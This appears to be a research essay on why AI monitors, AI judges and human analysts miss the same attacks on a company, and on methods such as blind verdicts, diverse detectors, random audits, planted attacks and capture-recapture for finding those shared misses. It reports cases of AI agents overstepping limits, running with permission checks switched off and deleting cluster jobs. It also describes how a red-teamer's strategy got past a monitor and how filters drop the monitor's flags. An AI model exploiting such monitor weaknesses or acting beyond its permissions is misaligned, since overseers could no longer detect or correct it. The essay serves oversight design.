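On the hardest generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, people caught 48.5% of the fakes and the four models averaged 5.9%. That gap may overstate people's advantage, because they also rejected 36% of real photographs. Someone who rejected images at random at that rate would have caught 36% of these fakes. People were right on about 55% of the images that most of the models got wrong. That is better than 36%, but much of it could also come from a general readiness to call images fake.

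The models, by contrast, needed strong evidence before they called an image fake. When the researchers combined each verdict with the judge's stated confidence, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. It might therefore catch more fakes if it required less evidence, including some that only people caught in the study.

The study still gives a good reason to add a person. According to the calculation in the table, Gemini 3 Flash and one person would both miss about 20% of all the fakes, roughly half of what the four models missed together. However, people also reject a third of the real photographs. The evidence that people and models have different blind spots is weaker, and an attacker could use the generator that is hardest for both.

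### Large panels, few votes

Correlated errors between models also appear on other tasks. Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Rewording the instructions barely changed that figure, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same questions, but this estimate may be too high because it treats people's answers to any one question as independent. Adding models doesn't close the gap. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on questions from the same source and found that they were still worth only about two votes.

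Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, got a higher figure of 3.5 votes for ten judges. They made the ten judges by giving five small models two styles of instruction each, and had them choose the better of two answers. Stronger models were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

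That ratio is high partly because strong models make few errors. By the earlier formula for joint misses, two judges that are each right 92% of the time and have a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong on about 5% of cases. The small models with the simpler instructions were right only 66% of the time and had a correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16%. A company that chose its judges only for low correlation would therefore get about three times as many joint errors.

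Mixing strong and weak models had a similar drawback. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the panel's effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0% for the six strong models but below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Models also make similar errors when they predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. The forecasts were scored against what later happened, so human labelling can't explain the high correlation between models.

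### Do better models err more alike?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for their accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, they have half of the possible extra agreement (9 of 18 percentage points), for a score of 0.5. The paper's own measure refines this score by treating two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every option.

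Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two large sets of multiple-choice questions, models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

An AI judge can also be too lenient toward models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had models mark each other's written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favored more similar models, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A monitor might likewise be too ready to accept the work of an agent built on a similar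 model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method. They studied over 350 models and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third if the models had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On this set, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with about 2.

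Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate this trend. If 5% of the "correct" answers are wrong, every perfect model will appear to err on the same 5% of questions. Weaker models make so many real mistakes that errors in the key would hardly matter. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in 15 small models' estimates of quantities. It found that 5.5% of the answers in the key might be wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. This result may not hold for models that are right 92% of the time, because a few wrong answers in the key could make up much of their apparent error.

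### Choosing a monitor from another family

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowers the error correlation but does little to reduce joint errors. A company that buys its monitor from a different developer than its agent may therefore not avoid many of these shared mistakes.

Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors. When the researchers considered only families with more than one model, the part due to correlation fell from 4.9% of false claims to 3.8%. The part expected by chance stayed at about 5%, because the models were no more accurate. Even that drop in correlation was statistically unclear when the researchers compared only models of similar size. Joint errors varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29% of false claims.

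Other experiments suggest that a model's family is a poor guide to which models will make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the highest correlations all came from different developers, and a panel of the best model from each of seven families was worth only 1.9 independent votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear family effect on how often models erred together on bad cases, after accounting for capability and task type. A company would learn more by testing particular pairs of models on harmful cases than by comparing their developers.

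### Mistakes that people share with models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found that people and models can fail on the same everyday problems. They asked 142 people and 46 models to choose between two endings for short scenes. In one, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often answered "warmer". People's accuracy varied with what was on the table, with 79% answering correctly for coffee but fewer than 1% for stew.

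People were right 71% of the time. Across types of problem, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the performance of Gemma 4 12B, the model that fitted them best. This overstates the similarity on individual problems, because the correlation was 0.40 across scenes that differed only in the object, such as coffee or stew.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. A second group of 70 people saw some problems twice, and their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge, though, that some scenes are ambiguous. For example, a reader may reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew.

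The best models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, because they avoided mistakes people often made. This is compatible with the findings about similar models, because as models improve, they may stop making the mistakes people make while their remaining mistakes become more alike.

A Google benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people and current models find different things hard. Across 19 types of simple problem, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest areas, though people found them easy.

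The way Kelly and colleagues chose the problems probably exaggerates this contrast. They kept a problem only if it looked easy for people and at least one model had failed it, which favours problems that people get right and models get wrong. They also tested people on 315 problems but the models on only 136 of these, so they compare the order of the categories rather than the scores. The models did share mistakes with each other. In one set of four closely related spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

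Whether people and models make the same mistakes therefore depends on the task. The analyst who closed the alert about the backup policy saw a maintenance window and assumed the work was routine. That mistake seems more like the soup problem than counting objects, because a familiar setting suggested an answer that one detail should have ruled out. This is only a guess, since none of these studies gave people and models the same security logs.

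### When people decide what is correct

The answer "warmer" to the stew question counts as a shared mistake only because Studdiford and Lupyan worked out the correct answer themselves. If they had used the majority's answer, "warmer" would have been marked correct, and a model that answered "colder" would have been marked wrong. A test that treats the majority's answer as correct can't detect mistakes that most people share with a model.

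Suppose the company has records of 1,000 thefts and labels each one with the majority verdict of five analysts, which is correct for 800 of them. The monitor misses 50 of those 800 and 100 of the other 200. It therefore misses 150 thefts, or 15%, and the analysts' majority also missed 100 of those 150, which gives an error correlation of 0.49. But a comparison against the labels would show no joint misses, because the labels treat the majority verdict as correct in every case.

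Using human labels as the correct answers affects some of the evidence about panels. Kohli, and Li and colleagues, both used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer when they arrived at about two votes, but people disagreed on many of the questions. If 60 of 100 people choose one answer and 40 choose another, the majority label treats the second answer as an error, and models that all choose it appear to share a mistake. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also treats human labels as the truth, but acknowledges that where the true answer is uncertain, some apparent model errors may be the annotators' errors.

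Li and colleagues show how much the choice of reference matters. They compared the same answers from 32 models first with the majority answer, then with the full spread of human answers. The switch raised the panel's effective size, a measure of how varied the models' errors are, from the equivalent of 2.8 people to 4.2 on one dataset and from 3.9 to 6.5 on another.

Kohli also tested the nine models on pairs of answers where the correct choice wasn't decided by a vote. The panel was still equivalent to only two independent votes, so majority labels are not the only reason the models' errors are correlated. But the test had no human judges, so it can't show which mistakes people share with the models.

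In the photograph study, the researchers knew which images a generator had made, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's opinion. This let them find the 15.2% of images that most people and most models got wrong. If they had used people's majority verdicts as the truth, that figure would have been zero.

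## Separating judgements and searching for shared misses

A company that suspects its analyst and its monitor of missing the same attacks can use blind verdicts and different detectors to reduce the misses they share. It can also look for attacks that both have already missed, using audits, planted attacks and two statistical methods. This search prevents future misses only if the company acts on what it finds.

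### Recording verdicts before sharing them

In blind first reading, each overseer commits to a verdict before seeing the other's. The company would give both the monitor and the analyst each session, but withhold the analyst's notes from the monitor and the monitor's score from the analyst. Software would lock both verdicts, then reveal them and send any disagreement to another person. This removes the correlation that comes from deference, but not the correlation that comes from shared evidence or shared training. It also doesn't necessarily make either overseer more accurate.

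The largest body of evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1.1 million women in England. In about a third of cases, the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Among women the first reader had cleared, the second recalled about 2.3% either way.

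So the second readers followed alarms but apparently not all-clears, the reverse of the pattern in the phishing trial. Almost all the cleared women were healthy, so the 2.3% could hide a change in how the second readers judged the few who had cancer. But the study's cancer counts also suggest that the second readers did not follow all-clears. Cancers the first reader had missed made up 8.6% of all cancers found with blinding and 9.3% without it. The centres found cancer in about the same share of women, 0.88% with blinding and 0.86% without.

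Blinding was associated with slightly fewer recalls, but it was not randomly assigned. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, which blinding can't explain, so the centres must have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study with a larger effect, in which screening caught 83% of cancers with blinding and 76% without, though there were also more biopsies of harmless tissue with blinding. The programme in that study had no third reader to settle disagreements.

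*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* gives a rough idea of how many extra recalls a second reader adds for each additional cancer found. Over 99,013 screenings, the first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers, or about 4.8 recalls per cancer. Blinded second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, or about 7.5 recalls per cancer. Because every second reader was blinded, these figures show the value of adding a second reader but not the value of blinding.

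Blinding can also fail in practice. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British reporting systems let the second reader unblind themselves. The company's analyst might not need to look up the monitor's suspicion scores, because if the queue is sorted by those scores, an item's position shows roughly what its score is.

### Detectors built differently

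The company could test detectors that work by other methods alongside its current one, run each pair on the same known attacks, and keep the pair with the fewest joint misses. If either detector can raise an alarm, the second can lower the joint-miss rate by being accurate, by having different weaknesses, or both. The main ongoing drawback is false alarms. If five detectors each flag 1% of harmless files and their errors are unrelated, together they will flag 4.9% of those files.

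Antivirus products are convenient for testing this because many vendors sell detectors for the same job. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) tested 32 antivirus engines on 1,599 malicious files that decoy computers had collected in 2008. The files had arrived through real attacks, so the researchers could identify them as malicious without relying on the engines. They submitted each file daily for up to 30 days, and no engine detected every file every time.

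Bishop and colleagues then dropped the six worst engines and tried every combination of the other 26. About 25% of pairs and 52% of triples caught everything, as did every set of 15. Still, 131 of the 325 pairs missed between 0.1% and 1% of submissions, while the best single engine missed 0.027%. A company that picked two of these engines at random would therefore have had at least a 40% chance of missing more submissions than if it had used the best engine alone.

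*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the work with 922 files from 2012 and 42 engines, and got broadly consistent results. It also found that engines can get worse. One stopped detecting 139 files it had previously recognised, perhaps because its vendor had deleted or merged some detection rules. Two engines that cover each other's gaps this year may not do so next year, so the company has to keep retesting them. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) found in simulations that using several engines substantially improves detection, and that three to seven is the best number.

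The two earlier studies used only malicious files, so they can't show how many false alarms the extra engines would have raised. They also relied on VirusTotal, a service that shares submitted files with all the vendors. An engine that missed a file on Monday might catch it on Friday because the vendor had received a copy. Nobody circulates copies of a new kind of theft by a company's own AI agent, so the company should expect a second product to help less than it did in these studies.

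### Auditing what nobody flagged

To find out how much both overseers miss, the company can draw sessions at random from those that neither flagged and have an auditor examine them. If a share p of unflagged sessions is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 sessions, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 300 clean sessions, the company can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of unflagged sessions are harmful. After n clean sessions, the limit is about 3/n. By the same rule, a pair of antivirus engines that caught all 1,599 files could still miss nearly 0.2% of similar ones.

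This assumes that the auditor would recognise every harmful session. An auditor who reads only the configuration log in the running case would call the backup theft clean, just as the analyst did. If the auditor can recognise only a quarter of the attacks the others missed, the limit rises from 1% to 4%, and if the auditor can recognise none of them, the audit gives no useful limit. So the audit needs another evidence channel, such as the storage log, even if the company can use it only for the sampled sessions.

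A limit of 1% may also be too loose to be useful. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 300 will be clean 97% of the time even if the overseers miss every attack. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean sessions, which would take 10,000 hours to review at 20 minutes each. The company would do better to sample sessions where a miss would do the most harm. If 2,000 unflagged sessions changed backup settings, a clean sample of 300 from that group would limit the number of harmful sessions in it to about 20.

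For rare events, a targeted search can cover far more records than a random audit. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for security incidents involving models that had internet access during tests. Its first search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents. Even if a random audit of 300 of the remaining transcripts had found no incidents, there could still have been up to about 4.7 million among them. But the targeted search could find only incidents that left the signs it looked for, and Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models it was checking.

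Neither method covers activity that nobody recorded. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was outside both logging and monitoring. The employee's agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic discovered this only because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

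### False threats in real luggage

The company can also plant attacks and count how many get past both overseers. Airports have done something similar for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied 1.2 million of these images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the false images were more likely to pass the covert tests. But they scored higher on the false images than on the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. The images can therefore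 help an airport compare screeners, but a screener who catches 90% of them will probably catch a smaller share of real threats.

One reason may be that some of the images look fake. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that unrealistic images may undermine the method in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Scores also rose over the four years, but the screeners may have become better at finding threats or just more familiar with the stored images.

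Planting mainly measures misses, but it may also reduce them by giving people feedback and making threats less rare. A dependable score requires many cases, though. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, and they recommend more if the results affect someone's job. They also advise airports to keep running covert tests, partly because a screener who learns that a bag contains no false threat may assume it contains no threat at all.

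To measure joint misses, the company has to show both overseers the same planted attacks, so it can test only attacks that its designers think of. Suppose the analyst and the monitor both miss 2% of the kinds of attack that the designers can imagine and 90% of the kinds they can't. If a fifth of real attacks are of the second kind, the company will measure a joint-miss rate of 2%, while the true rate is 19.6%. The company can narrow this gap by hiring outsiders to design some of the attacks and giving them time to study the monitor.

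### From a flag to a person

AI companies also use planted attacks to test offline monitoring, in which an AI monitor reads transcripts of other AI agents' work after the fact and passes suspicious ones to people. A 2026 review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, concludes that outsiders can't judge how well this works from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

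OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, because the monitor could then be missing everything they miss.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but GovAI objects that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. GovAI therefore asks companies to publish what share of agents' work they monitor, what share of planted attacks reaches human reviewers, what share the reviewers escalate and how long detection takes. It also asks them to make the planted attacks resemble real ones.

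Losses at each stage compound. Suppose a company monitors 60% of its agents' work, the monitor flags 95% of the attacks in that work, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of the attacks that reach them. Only 41% of all attacks then get a response, although the company could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate.

Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview includes one small test of the later stages. Anthropic put five planted transcripts into a day's traffic, and four got through the filters to the reviewers' list. With only five cases, the true share that gets through could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The filters discard 95% of the monitor's flags, so they could drop many real problems. The monitor flagged two real incidents in which the model mistakenly deleted large numbers of cluster jobs, but neither made it through the filters.

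The same report shows how much the result depends on who designs the attacks. Anthropic's monitor flagged all of the company's synthetic dangerous transcripts. But a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, and the monitor flagged almost none of the transcripts that used their best strategy. Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without being told about them. That may be true of this model, but the planted tests didn't check this assumption about the attacker.

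Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. This improves coverage, the first of the stages above, but doesn't show outsiders how many attacks the filters lose.

### Estimating the attacks nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking how many in a second catch already have marks. The company can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many real attacks occurred. Suppose an investigation of the flags confirms that the monitor found 80 attacks and the analyst found 70, including 60 that both found.

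| | Monitor found | Monitor missed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst found | 60 | 10 |
| Analyst missed | 20 | ? |

The monitor found 60 of the analyst's 70 attacks, or 86%. If it found the same share of all attacks, the total is

80 × 70 / 60 ≈ 93

Together the overseers found 90 different attacks, so the estimate implies that both missed about three others. The calculation takes almost no extra work once investigators have confirmed the flags. It doesn't prevent misses, and it is right only if the two overseers' misses are unrelated.

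If there were 120 attacks, both overseers would have missed 30, which is 27 more than the estimate. Their errors would then have a correlation of 0.48, with the analyst finding three-quarters of the attacks that the monitor found but only a quarter of those it missed. This correlation can't be inferred from the three known numbers, because they would be the same whether the empty cell contained three attacks or 30.

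Several of the causes discussed earlier could produce this result. For instance, 27 attacks might have left no record, while the overseers' misses among the other 93 were unrelated to one another. Capture-recapture would then have correctly estimated the number of attacks that someone could have caught from the records, but the company wanted the total number of attacks.

The estimate becomes less accurate if the analyst defers to the monitor. If seeing the monitor's flags leads the analyst to confirm eight attacks they would otherwise have missed, the analyst's total rises to 78 and the overlap to 68. The estimated number of joint misses then falls from 3.3 to 1.8, even though both overseers still miss the same 30 attacks. The company should therefore use the verdicts each overseer recorded before seeing the other's.

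Gorbett and colleagues found a similar bias in the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates judges' error rates from how often they agree. On a set of film reviews, it underestimated shared error for most pairs of AI models. A company that uses such methods should treat the estimate as a likely minimum when it expects positive correlation. It can also calculate how the estimate would change if the overseers were more strongly linked. For example, if the analyst's odds of finding an attack are three times as high when the monitor has also found it, the total comes to 100.

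### Counting shared contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that works even if the models' errors are related and nobody knows the right answers. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a minimum for how often the two models accept the same false claim.

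In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look exactly like those of two models that got the pair right.

No amount of unlabelled data can expose those four mistakes. If someone swapped which claim in a pair was true, a shared mistake would become a shared correct answer, but the models' verdicts would stay the same. To tell the two situations apart, the company needs outside evidence about which claim is true.

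To use the check, the company could ask its monitor and a second model whether a session sent data outside the company, and separately whether it kept all data inside. The company would have to write the opposite claims and run the extra queries, and the guarantee would fail if a badly written pair allowed both claims to be true. In the running case, two models that read only the configuration log might well agree that the data stayed inside and reject the opposite claim. Both would be wrong, but the floor would not count their shared error.

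A low floor is therefore weak evidence of safety. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the floor captured between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For classifiers they had trained on both claims in each pair, it captured as little as 5%, because these classifiers rarely contradicted themselves. Training a monitor to be more consistent could lower the floor without making the monitor more accurate.

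The company can look for some of the remaining errors by reviewing verdicts an overseer was unsure about. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two classifiers had both accepted and ranked them, starting with those the less confident classifier came closest to rejecting. With one type of classifier, 23% of the top tenth were false, compared with 10% of the whole list. Mistakes that overseers share and are confident about would still rank near the bottom of such a list, so the company should also spend some review time on randomly chosen sessions.
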